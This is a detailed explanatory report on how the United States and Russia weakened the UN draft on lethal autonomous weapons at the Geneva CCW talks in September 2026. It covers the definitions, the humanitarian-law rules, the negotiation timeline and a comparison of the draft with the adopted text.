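# How the United States and Russia weakened the UN draft on autonomous weapons in September 2026

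## The Geneva talks, the weapons and the law they concern

In the early hours of 5 September 2026, government experts meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed on a set of non-binding paragraphs that may one day become the content of an international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. US and Russian delegates had spent the last day cutting safeguards from the draft, including a requirement that people review targets AI has picked, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post story by the Indian news agency IANS. Critics such as Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), object that the cuts weakened provisions with wide support, while the two governments say the existing law of war is enough.

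### Which weapons the talks are about

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon system that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. To identify means, roughly, to recognise something as a possible target, to select is to settle on a particular one, and to engage is to apply force to it. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, say that LAWS are commonly described in much the same way. By the end of 2025, diplomats in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, the body that held the talks, had reached a working definition that differs only in detail (*Rolling text*, 2025).

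The working definition came with clarifications. A weapon still counts as autonomous even if an operator sets the target parameters in advance, such as "tanks inside this square", or if its owner uses it only to destroy equipment and nobody dies. The second clarification was a way around a long dispute over the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word because it is in the group's title and mandate. Most states wanted to remove it, arguing that death is an effect of how someone uses a weapon, not a property of the weapon.

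States had a similar dispute over the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore wanted a system to count only if it performs all three functions, because otherwise the talks might cover ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others, replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding the word could narrow the category. Bruun and colleagues think these seemingly technical disputes reflect states' interests in how many weapons a future instrument would cover, which seems right given that the argument lasted two years.

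The Russian Veter, an explosive drone that destroys itself on its target, is a likely example of a LAWS. KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* reported an estimate that Russian forces had deployed some 3,000 of them to Ukraine, and described them as capable of detecting and engaging targets autonomously. The definition depends on capability, so the Veter could meet it even if crews do not let the drones choose their own targets on every flight.

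Two other kinds of weapon technology often get the same "killer robot" label in the press and fall outside the definition:

- **Remotely piloted drones.** The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper sits at a ground station, watches the video feed, chooses the target and releases the missile. The aircraft has no one on board, but people do the selecting and the engaging.
- **AI targeting aids.** Here software proposes targets and a person decides whether to strike them. IANS, again drawing on the Washington Post, reported that the US military used a chatbot made by the company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran.

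The Iran figure averages about one target every minute and a half. Many people can review targets at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone looked at each one, but it suggests why the border between a targeting aid and an autonomous weapon worries people. If the person who gives final approval accepts every target the system proposes, the two may differ very little in practice. Blanchard and Goussac (2025) point out in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* that both raise the question of what people still do in a decision to use force, but that governments discuss military AI in general mostly in other forums. The Geneva group's remit covers only LAWS.

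### The law on attacks

All the governments involved agree that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons. Three of its rules come up constantly, and their fullest written form is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified that protocol, though it accepts the core of the three rules as binding custom.

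Suppose a commander learns that an enemy truck loaded with artillery shells has stopped beside a bakery.

*Distinction* is the rule that attackers must tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and direct attacks only at the former. They may lawfully direct an attack at the truck, but not at the bakery or the people queuing outside it.

Under the rule of *proportionality*, an attack is unlawful if the harm to civilians that the attacker expects as a side effect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Destroying one truck might justify the risk of broken windows, but it would be very hard to argue that it justifies killing thirty people in a bread queue. Someone has to judge this before the attack, without a formula, using the information available at the time.

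*Precautions* are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. The commander must do everything feasible to verify that the truck is military. The commander must also choose a weapon and a moment that keep the harm down, for example by using a smaller warhead or waiting an hour until the queue has gone, and must call off the strike if it becomes clear that the target is not what it seemed.

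Now suppose the commander launches a drone that circles until its software finds something to hit, with instructions to look for ammunition trucks across forty square kilometres for the next two hours. The commander has not seen the truck or the bakery, and they may not be there yet. The rules are the same, but people must now apply them before launch to scenes that do not yet exist, and rely on the machine to behave as they assumed. Burkhalter reports in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* that the UN and the Red Cross worry such systems may be unable to tell a combatant from a protected person in real time. The group had provisionally agreed by December 2025 that IHL places its obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines, so using software to choose targets does not transfer those obligations to it.

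Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this legal review itself, needs no outside approval and does not have to publish the result. The review can be fairly self-contained for a missile, because the missile's behavior stays the same from year to year. Software that changes with an update or new training data is harder to review, so the 2025 text included a new review whenever a modification significantly affects how a system finds and attacks its targets.

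The 2025 text listed legal reviews among the measures that states "should" take in addition to their legal obligations. In March, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) objected that Article 36 already makes these reviews a legal obligation, and asked for the phrase about additional measures to be removed.

### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose full title refers to weapons that "may be deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects". The treaty itself contains general provisions, while the actual bans and restrictions are in separate protocols. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists five in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. They cover weapons that injure by fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding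 lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The parties can negotiate further protocols, and a binding agreement on autonomous weapons would most naturally be the sixth. Fourteen states, including Argentina and the Philippines, submitted a draft "Protocol VI" in 2023.

UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 High Contracting Parties, the treaty's term for states that have joined it. They include the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine. Each state chooses which protocols to accept. In March 2025, the protocol on undetectable fragments had 121 parties and the one on explosive remnants had 99. A government could therefore allow a new protocol to be adopted without having to join it.

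It could, however, stop the protocol from coming into being for anyone else. The CCW takes its decisions by consensus, meaning that a proposal passes if no party objects, and one firm objection blocks it however large the majority. The same rule applies when the expert group adopts a report. This favours governments that are content with the existing law, because they lose very little if a meeting ends without agreement, while those that want new rules lose a year's work.

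States could instead negotiate outside the CCW. The UN General Assembly does not need consensus, and states negotiated the treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) outside the UN. Yet Bruun and colleagues found that most states still considered the CCW the most suitable place to discuss autonomous weapons. One reason, according to Blanchard and Goussac's interviews, is that supporters of a treaty want to keep in the talks a small group of mostly Western states that will discuss these weapons only there.

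### From expert meetings to the 2023 mandate

The Geneva talks followed public pressure. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a treaty against "fully autonomous weapons", and in 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, urged national moratoriums. Later that year, at the suggestion of Brazil and France, the CCW's parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. Such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to all parties, as well as to other states, international organisations and campaign groups.

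The expert group's first notable product was a list of eleven guiding principles in 2019. They affirmed that international humanitarian law continues to apply to all weapon systems, that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines, and that the interaction between people and machines should ensure compliance with the law. Article 36 (2019), a British disarmament group named after the provision on legal reviews, observed that the final version added only one paragraph to the 2018 list. The principles did not address whether any new law was necessary.

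The September 2026 talks resembled that 2019 session. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, the last day in 2019 ran until 3am, with Russia and the United States objecting to references to human control, among other things. Reaching Critical Will is a disarmament campaign that favours a ban, so its account of who was to blame is partisan, but other accounts describe a similar pattern. In 2021 the group could not agree on any conclusions, and the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* traced this to Russia and other opponents. The CCW's five-yearly Review Conference that December could agree only on ten more days of talks.

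The group did better in May 2023, though how much better is disputed. Its report mainly concluded that states must not use these weapons if the weapons cannot be used in compliance with IHL. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) called this circular, and as a statement of law it is, because it forbids what the law already forbids. But Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the report also covered limits on the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, as well as the training of operators. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2023) saw the report as a framework of non-binding prohibitions and limits that states could use as a basis for new rules, provided they made them more specific.

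In November 2023 the parties met to decide what the group should do next. They could not confirm their rules of procedure, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* describes a full day of argument in which Russia accepted none of the chair's proposals, followed by closed talks on the new mandate. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2023), the parties told the group to draw up the elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", along with any other measures that seemed possible. The group was to report to the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026.

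The words about "nature" made the deal possible because they left open whether the instrument would bind anyone. Since 2018 the group had had roughly four options: a treaty with prohibitions and regulations, a political declaration, a document explaining how existing law applies, or no further legal measures. The 2023 mandate did not commit the group to any of them. Opponents of a treaty could therefore help write the elements as guidance, while its supporters could see the same paragraphs as the outline of a treaty.

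From how the talks went, this seems to have had a drawback. No one drafting a given sentence knew whether it would become law or advice, so a cautious legal adviser would read every "must" as possible future law. The question was still open after the mandate ended, because the November 2026 conference settled on an instrument that "may not carry any legal obligations", according to the Guardian, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

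### The rolling text and the two tiers

The group had ten days of formal meetings a year from 2024 to 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired it. At the second session of 2024 he put forward a working draft, which he called a rolling text, assembled from states' proposals. Delegations read through it repeatedly, and he revised it between readings. By late 2025 it had five parts, which delegates called boxes. They covered the definition of LAWS, the application of IHL, prohibitions and regulations, further measures such as legal review and testing, and responsibility.

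According to a note at the head of the December 2025 version, the paragraphs had only provisional consensus, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Negotiators often use this rule because it lets a government accept a compromise in one place while it waits to see what it gets in another. The rule also lets any party reopen any paragraph on the last night.

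The rolling text had a two-tier structure, prohibiting certain systems and uses and permitting the remaining systems subject to limits. In the December 2025 version, the prohibitions covered, for instance, LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate and LAWS whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. A drone that attacks anything warm would clearly be prohibited. The conditions for other systems included restrictions on targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and some means of deactivating the weapon in time. A ship's automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles would presumably be permitted under these conditions. It may have to fire faster than any sailor could, but it targets a narrow class of objects and the crew can switch it off.

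The two-tier approach had growing support by 2025, partly because it commits states to little. Blanchard and Goussac note that such a document can either describe existing law or create new law. States that favoured the approach still disagreed about which weapons belonged in which tier. Because the prohibitions mostly repeat international humanitarian law, anything the text adds to existing law must come largely from the conditions on permitted systems.

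The most contested condition was human judgement and control. Most states accepted In den Bosch's formula, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", because the amount of control a weapon needs differs between an empty sea and a city. The dispute was over whether this wording restated a duty states already had or imposed one they had never accepted. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that IHL already requires human control and judgement by implication. The United States held that they are useful guidance on how to comply with the law, but that the law does not require them.

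By then many states supported a treaty. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, counted over 70 by the end of the session of 2–6 March 2026, after a group of African states joined them. That same week the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations rejected as too weak. In den Bosch told Reuters that month that the UN Secretary-General's target of a binding treaty by the end of 2026 would realistically be missed, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. He published another version of the rolling text on 5 June, and a draft final report followed on 7 July. The group had five days of scheduled meetings left, starting on 31 August, to agree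 on the report.

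## The last week of talks and the closed final day

When the session opened on Monday 31 August, delegates had two texts to work from. One was the draft final report of 7 July, whose substantive part was the rolling text of 5 June without its five boxes. The other was a list of "additional suggestions", alternative wordings for some of the paragraphs, which In den Bosch had sent out on 11 August. He said the suggestions were only meant to stimulate discussion and did not revise the draft, but in practice they became the working text because he built the first three days around them.

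Most of the public evidence about that week comes from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of transcripts of the open meetings. The UN does not treat the transcripts as official records. Speech-recognition software produces them, so individual words and paragraph numbers may be wrong.

### Monday to Wednesday

In den Bosch told delegates on Monday that they had the room for only 30 more hours. He skipped the general statements and began work on the text, starting with the definition of LAWS and the paragraphs on human judgement and control. He planned to circulate a revised draft report midweek and spend the remaining days adopting it. He also expected to hold informal consultations on Tuesday and Thursday evening.

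Informal consultations are meetings outside the formal session, normally without a webcast, in which delegates can try out wording without committing their governments. The parties had already met this way twice in June and three times in August. Observers, who include campaign groups, research institutes and the Red Cross, had one consultation of their own, on 24 June.

Russia attached a condition to the presence of observers. When In den Bosch came to the rules of procedure, usually a formality, the Russian delegate agreed to them on the understanding that non-governmental organisations would take part on the same terms as at the previous session. If any of these organisations politicised the work or accused a state, the delegate said, the agreement would be void and the group would have to reconsider the question. In den Bosch replied that he took note, and nobody else asked to speak.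 Campaigners therefore began the week knowing that, at least on Russia's reading, one accusation against Russia could reopen the question of their attendance.

On Tuesday the group discussed human judgement and control at length, and in the evening it met informally on the definition. On Wednesday morning In den Bosch said this had brought "only some progress", according to the United Nations transcript, and that delegates really had to step up if they wanted a result by Friday. He added consultations that evening, from 7:30 to 10, on the human role in the use of force, open only to High Contracting Parties.

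In the formal meetings that day, observers and governments spoke in turn. Stop Killer Robots spoke straight after Russia, and Mexico and Singapore both accepted the Red Cross's proposed wording on testing, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon. Stop Killer Robots campaigns mainly on human control, but its delegates could not attend the evening meeting on that subject.

The United States and Russia stated many of their objections in public on Wednesday. The morning began with an awkward silence, and In den Bosch joked that he was about to take all his suggestions as accepted. Russia then asked to delete two paragraphs and a sub-paragraph, and said it could not easily accept terms such as predictability and explainability without definitions. The US delegation repeated that it could not accept several paragraphs as drafted, saying they misstated IHL or went beyond the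 group's mandate. It called a solution "essential to reaching consensus this week".

Other governments were already worried about deletions. Ukraine was open to more editing but said it would find it hard to support removing whole paragraphs. Spain did not think it sensible, after three years of meetings, to ask for paragraphs to be deleted or to introduce new terms. Two days before the end, everyone in the room knew that the United States and Russia would not accept parts of the text as they stood, but the others could not know how much of it the two would manage to remove.

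### The revised draft of Thursday 3 September

On Thursday morning, In den Bosch's team circulated the revised draft as a conference room paper (CRP), a working document for people at the meeting, numbered CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1/Rev.1. In that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that he had already made several concessions.

He had removed one much-debated paragraph, which according to Austria dealt with manufacturing, among other things. He took it out because he could not find a suitable verb. Some governments rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He had also cut back a paragraph on states' internal mechanisms for dealing with violations, which Russia had called interference in domestic affairs. He kept the terms that Russia found unclear but explained what they meant in this text.

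Delegates read the draft until 12:30, then fifteen governments gave their first reactions before lunch. South Korea, Portugal, France and Canada could accept it more or less as it was. "We are actually there," the South Korean delegate said. Australia and Japan broadly supported it.

Switzerland, Austria, Brazil and Belgium were less happy. Switzerland called the draft a "possible landing zone" but also the minimum it needed, and warned that any further deletion or dilution could endanger the whole package. Brazil said that wholesale deletions would be untenable. Belgium found the revised paragraphs far from perfect and saw them as a foundation that should only be strengthened. These governments had accepted a compromise assuming it was the last one, which left them in a weak position if others demanded more concessions.

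Russia and the United States spoke last before the break, and both were friendly. The Russian delegate called the draft "another step in the right direction", said it showed the discussions had not been for nothing, and promised to help In den Bosch fulfil the mandate. The delegate added that some points still needed fine-tuning and that Russia had not yet had time to study the new passages.

The US delegate judged the text by three tests that Switzerland had proposed about half an hour earlier: whether it was legally sound, whether it kept the two-tier approach, and whether it was a good enough basis for the next phase. The delegate said the second and third seemed "well addressed" and described the remaining legal work as "really a technical exercise".

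These replies conceded less than their tone suggested when compared with what both delegations had said on Wednesday. Fine-tuning can include removing a paragraph, and a government that thinks a paragraph misstates the law may well regard deleting it as a technical matter. Switzerland and the United States both wanted a legally sound text, but they meant different things by it. Switzerland meant a text that did not weaken existing obligations, while the US delegate wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to mark clearly anything that was not a legal principle.

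The friendliness may still have been sincere, since both governments joined the consensus in the end, when either could have blocked the report. In den Bosch, a lawyer himself, replied to the Americans that the group had to get the law right, but added in French that they should not be overzealous about it. At least eight more delegations were waiting to speak when he stopped for lunch.

He planned an open reading of the draft, paragraph by paragraph, from three o'clock, leaving out the definition, which he was still thinking about, and the four paragraphs that included the human role. Those four were the most sensitive part of the new draft, and many delegations regarded them as a package. He sent them straight to a private, informal meeting that evening, which he thought was a better place to settle them.

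### Friday 4 September

By late Friday afternoon, it was unclear whether the talks would produce a report. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported for Reuters that most countries supported the draft but that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions, according to two diplomatic sources. One source said the window for an agreement was getting smaller. The other feared that delegates would run out of time, or that provisions they had discussed for years could be dropped.

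Two diplomats told Le Poidevin that Washington had also lobbied outside the talks, sending at least six countries formal diplomatic requests to back its position on the draft. One of them took this as a sign that the Americans were trying to reach consensus. That is a fair reading, since a government that only wants to block a text under the consensus rule doesn't need allies. A government trying to get a weaker text adopted would also lobby this way.

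That evening In den Bosch called delegates back for a short formal meeting. He wanted to put on record how the group understood the definition before it adopted the paragraph later that night. He said that a system's capabilities mattered, not the purpose it was designed for. He then asked for comments, and only Turkey spoke.

Turkey's delegate had written a statement to deliver when the group adopted the report, but said that this would not be possible and read it out early. It is one of the few formal explanations of a vote-like decision from that night that anyone can consult, in the United Nations transcript. Turkey was ready to join consensus on the basis of the paragraphs agreed so far, on several understandings:

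- The elements created no new legal obligations, and "must" in the text only reflected duties that a state already had. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it did not accept that duties from that treaty bound it through this text.
- References to control and human judgement set no new standard and did not require constant direct human control of a weapon.
- The group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument.

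Le Poidevin lists Turkey among the states that, like the United States, preferred guidelines to a binding treaty. If Turkey could accept most of the text by then, the remaining opposition was probably narrow.

The paragraph numbers in Turkey's statement also suggest that some of the cutting took place before the final closed meeting began. On Thursday morning the substantive part of the draft ran to at least paragraph 47, with the recommendations after it. By Friday evening Turkey's delegate was citing the recommendations as paragraph 46, so the count had fallen by at least two. The missing paragraphs may have been merged with others instead of deleted, and the software may have transcribed a number wrongly, but the drop fits with the deletions Reuters reported on Friday afternoon.

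In den Bosch then recommended that the group suspend the meeting and "stop the clock", and that the High Contracting Parties reconvene in Room 3 at 19:30 to finalise and adopt the report. The group's mandate allowed it to meet only until 4 September, so delegates agreed to the diplomatic fiction that the day would not end until they had finished. The transcript ends with the suspension.

The UN shortened this recording from 3 hours and 14 minutes to 9 minutes. The missing three hours most likely came from a microphone left running while delegates waited or talked informally, because the transcript, which software made from the long version, contains only about nine minutes' worth of speech. The UN also trimmed Monday's recording by 28 minutes.

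The parties adopted the report by consensus in the early hours of Saturday 5 September. Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on the laws of war, called his post on the adoption "The three o'clock follies", which suggests it happened at about 3am. In November, he described the report as "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Human Rights Watch had used almost the same words two days after the session.

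The Reuters report on the outcome, which the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat published as *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026), was more positive. It called the agreement a significant step after more than a decade of talks, and said Washington had sought flexibility in areas including the exercise of human judgement. It also quoted Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, who said three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours".

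### The closed doors and their precedent

Private talks were normal in this process, but on Friday the parties were also to take the final decision in a closed meeting. Outsiders could not watch the meeting, or check afterwards which delegation had asked for which change.

The group had ended a session in much the same way three years earlier. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023), the chair, Brazilian ambassador Damico, invited selected states to informal talks on the evening of Thursday 18 May 2023 that continued through Friday. He returned to the formal meeting ten minutes before it was due to end. The talks then went on informally, and when campaigners and the Red Cross came into the room, Russia asked for them to leave. Many states objected, but Damico ruled that the observers had to go. The parties adopted their report at about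 1am.

Article 36 gives the same dates, with the exclusion on Friday 19 May and the agreement in the early hours of 20 May, and says that observer states and international organisations also had to leave. Both accounts come from groups that were excluded or were close allies of those excluded, so their anger about the result is unsurprising, but they agree on the sequence of events. Campaigners had already been forced out of the annual meeting of the CCW's parties in November 2022, as Stop Killer Robots complained in *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots* (2022).

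The 2023 case differed in that Russia demanded the exclusion in front of witnesses. In September 2026, In den Bosch invited only the parties to Room 3, as he had on Wednesday evening, and neither Reuters nor the retellings of the Washington Post's story name a government that asked him to. He may have remembered Russia's condition from Monday and wanted to avoid a fight about observers with only hours left, but nothing he said in the open meeting shows this.

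### The Washington Post's account

For three weeks, the public knew little about the final night beyond what Reuters and the campaign groups had reported. On 26 September the Washington Post published a much more detailed account, based on three people familiar with the negotiations and on documents it had reviewed. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) quotes its main claim, that US and Russian diplomats "hammered away at the document" for roughly 15 hours on the last day.

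According to the Post, the United States and Russia removed the requirement that systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a provision on ethical considerations, and the human check on targets picked by AI. They did this behind closed doors, after the UN had switched off its cameras and, IANS adds, after civil society observers had been asked to leave. One of the Post's sources called it death by a thousand paper cuts, a remark that InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) also repeated.

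The Post reported that each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers. IANS interpreted this as nearly twice as many legal experts as many other countries had. But the Post's sentence, as quoted by NV, compares the ten lawyers with the entire "diplomatic presence of other delegations". 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also read it that way. On this reading, a typical delegation had five or six people in total. The Post wrote that changes came so fast that the smaller delegations were "left dizzied".

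This is plausible in a negotiation under time pressure. A delegate from a small country, with one colleague and no military lawyer, might see a reworded sentence on the screen at midnight. The delegate would have to work out whether the change weakens a duty under international humanitarian law, compare it with other paragraphs that may have changed an hour earlier, and perhaps reach someone in the capital for instructions. A delegation with ten lawyers can give each paragraph to a different person. Under the consensus rule, the small country could still have objected, but it would then have been responsible for the collapse of three years' work.

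Outlets in India, China and Ukraine, including NV, retold the Post's story within a day. They all relied on the Post for what happened in the closed meeting, so together they count as only one account of it. Support from other sources for that account varies considerably from point to point.

There is good evidence that the closed meeting took place. During the open session, In den Bosch invited only the High Contracting Parties, and the public transcript stops when they leave for Room 3. Le Poidevin's reporting also gives independent support for late American and Russian deletions. It relied on two diplomatic sources while the talks were still going on, though they may be some of the same people who later spoke to the Post.

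Only the Post gives the figure of 15 hours, and the closed meeting in Room 3 cannot account for all of it. That meeting began at 19:30, so 15 hours would have run until 10:30 on Saturday morning, long after the parties had adopted the report. If they finished at about three, the 15 hours began at about noon on Friday. The figure must therefore include much of Friday's daytime work and at least a few minutes of formal meeting on camera. Shorter versions of the story, in which the two delegations did everything in one secret night session, probably compress a longer process. Even so, 15 hours is half the meeting time that In den Bosch had announced for the whole week.

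The Post is also the only source for the number of lawyers and the confusion among smaller delegations. Its three sources are anonymous, which is normal for closed talks, and the retellings do not show whether all of them were in the room or which governments, if any, they worked for. The critics it quoted by name, van Rooijen and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, belong to organisations that had to stay outside. Coyle said that the US team consisted of State Department diplomats, Pentagon representatives and lawyers "prepared to defend U.S. military autonomy". She could have learned who was on the team from the open meetings earlier in the week, but she could not have watched them work on the final night.

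The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the United Nations did not respond to the Post's requests for comment. On 4 September, Russia's mission in Geneva had not commented to Reuters, and the US mission had not immediately replied. The deletions are easier to check than how they came about, because In den Bosch's Thursday draft was posted on the UN's meeting page and anyone can compare it with the report that the parties adopted.

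## What the draft said and what the adopted text says

The paragraphs on autonomous weapons went through several versions between June and September 2026, and different governments were behind the changes at each stage. UNODA (2026) lists the June, July, August and Thursday texts, a separate suggestion of 31 August for the definition, and the adopted report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). The report's official adoption date is Friday 4 September because the group had stopped the clock.

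Paragraph numbers changed between versions, so it is safer to match provisions by content. Legal reviews, for example, were in paragraph 38 in July, 39 in August, 38 again on Thursday and 37 by Friday evening.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) goes through the main provisions of the July draft one by one. A week after the session, In den Bosch summarised the adopted elements to the committee preparing the Review Conference, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch listed what the final version had lost. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quoted and analysed the new definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law.

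| Matter | June and July drafts | Thursday revision | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | Weapons and "functionally integrated" components that can identify, select and engage a target | Held back while In den Bosch worked on it | Weapons and components "operating together", capable of lethal engagement |
| Prohibitions | No use of systems that cannot comply with IHL, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit; no attacks on civilians; no manufacture, stockpiling or transfer of unlawful systems | Manufacture paragraph removed | Restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law remain, according to Human Rights Watch |
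| Human control | Human judgement and control, with four practical measures | Reworded, then sent to private talks | Still required, with measures; the Washington Post reported the loss of a human check on AI-picked targets |
| Scope of applicable law | International law, and IHL in particular | One paragraph brought into line with the CCW's preamble | Law "applicable in armed conflict" in In den Bosch's summary; IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch |
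| Ethical considerations | One reference, among the measures of control | No change announced | Gone |
| Design and development | States to take the elements into account in design, development and use | Kept, with a clearer statement of what it did not cover | References gone |
| Legal reviews | Reviews of new systems and of significant modifications | Adjusted to states' differing obligations | Still a "must" on Friday evening, in Turkey's statement |
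| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | All four required | Kept, with explanations | All four gone |
| Bias | Measures against unintended bias and against automation bias, people's excessive trust in a machine's output | Kept; Armenia welcomed this | Not among the cuts that Human Rights Watch listed |
| Accountability and investigations | People remain responsible; states must have ways to investigate possible violations | Investigations paragraph cut to its essentials | Measures on responsibility and accountability remain |
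| Caveats and recommendations | Recommendation to endorse the elements, with qualifiers about legal effect | Endorse the elements; decide on future work by consensus | The same two steps, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" |

Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but its list concerns the wording of a public document, and any government could have corrected the list. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria also complained to the preparatory committee about deleted paragraphs and "partly fundamental changes" that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had introduced at the last minute. Still, Austria is a party to the convention and could attend the closed meeting, so its statement adds an on-the-record account to those of the anonymous sources cited by Reuters and the Post.

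How much the text lost depends partly on which draft is compared with the adopted report. The four terms about predictability were in earlier drafts, were absent from the December 2025 version by the GGE on LAWS, came back in June and were gone again by September. Comparing only the December version with the adopted report would not show that deletion, but it would show the loss of the ethics reference, the manufacture paragraph and the design clause.

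Some provisions had disappeared before the last week began. The ICRC pointed out that the July draft no longer restricted these weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus can become a military objective because it carries soldiers, then go back to carrying schoolchildren before the weapon reaches it, whereas a tank's status seldom changes in this way. The ICRC wanted the restriction back, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Yet it also called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations, so the organisation with perhaps the most extensive demands had already accepted much less than it wanted before the final week.

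### Paragraph 25 and the meaning of "capable"

Paragraph 25 defines LAWS, though the group called the definition a characterisation to avoid suggesting that it was final. The June draft required the weapon's technological components to be "functionally integrated" and the whole to be able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a person operating it. The adopted text refers instead to components "operating together", and requires a combination that "is capable of" engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

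The words about loss of life are new and look like a victory for the governments that had wanted lethality in the definition. Taken alone, they would let a government argue that a drone it sends only against empty trucks is not a LAWS. In den Bosch tried to prevent that argument on Friday evening by recording, according to the United Nations transcript, that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement. A drone that could kill someone therefore counts as a LAWS even when its owner uses it only on empty trucks. The new words probably exclude only systems that cannot kill at all, perhaps an interceptor that throws a net over other drones.

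He also recorded that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. This matters for weapons with more than one mode. Suppose a company sells an armed drone as a remotely piloted aircraft, but its software also has a mode in which the drone finds and attacks vehicles by itself. A definition based on primary function might exclude the drone, since pilots fly it nearly all the time. Under the adopted definition, it is a LAWS once the autonomous mode works.

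Under a sub-paragraph that follows, a system still counts as autonomous if people only describe the possible targets beforehand, as in the 2025 text. It does not count as autonomous if they have determined a specific target or a "specific group of targets" themselves. Delegations had asked what a specific group was, and In den Bosch answered that it was one that the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined, such as a particular formation they had identified.

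An officer who sees six tanks on a video feed and fires six missiles at them has determined the group, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, but one who sets the missiles to attack any tanks they find in the valley has only described a class. Sari (2026), in a working paper on target verification, describes target selection as a process in which people and machines narrow a pool of candidates in several stages. On his account, even a genuinely autonomous weapon doesn't automate the whole process, because people have already chosen some of the criteria. Paragraph 25 in effect concerns who carries out the last stage, narrowing a class of objects to the particular ones that the weapon hits.

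In den Bosch's explanations are good evidence of how the group understood its own words, because he gave them in a formal meeting before the adoption and nobody objected. However, Turkey was the only delegation that spoke afterwards, and it began by saying that it would not talk about paragraph 25. The explanations are also not part of the report, so a government that later prefers a narrower reading could reply that it agreed to the paragraph and not to the chair's commentary.

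Sari's doubts are about the other change, from "functionally integrated" to "operating together". He reads the old phrase to mean that a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to operate. His example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the old phrase the station was not part of the weapon system. In den Bosch had defended the new phrase on Monday afternoon, saying that it conveyed the same meaning and avoided a term that delegations might understand in different ways. EJIL: Talk! quotes this defence, and Sari finds it questionable.

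Sari's main reason is the way armed forces now connect their equipment. In a network of sensors, software and weapons, a drone may spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and the nearest launcher may fire. An hour later, different machines may do each job. Nobody designed that particular combination as a weapon, and nobody can predict which combination will form. Sari adds that the word "capable" might cover individual components simply because they could contribute to an attack. They might then need a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, even if they are not weapons themselves. He says it is unclear whether the group intended this.

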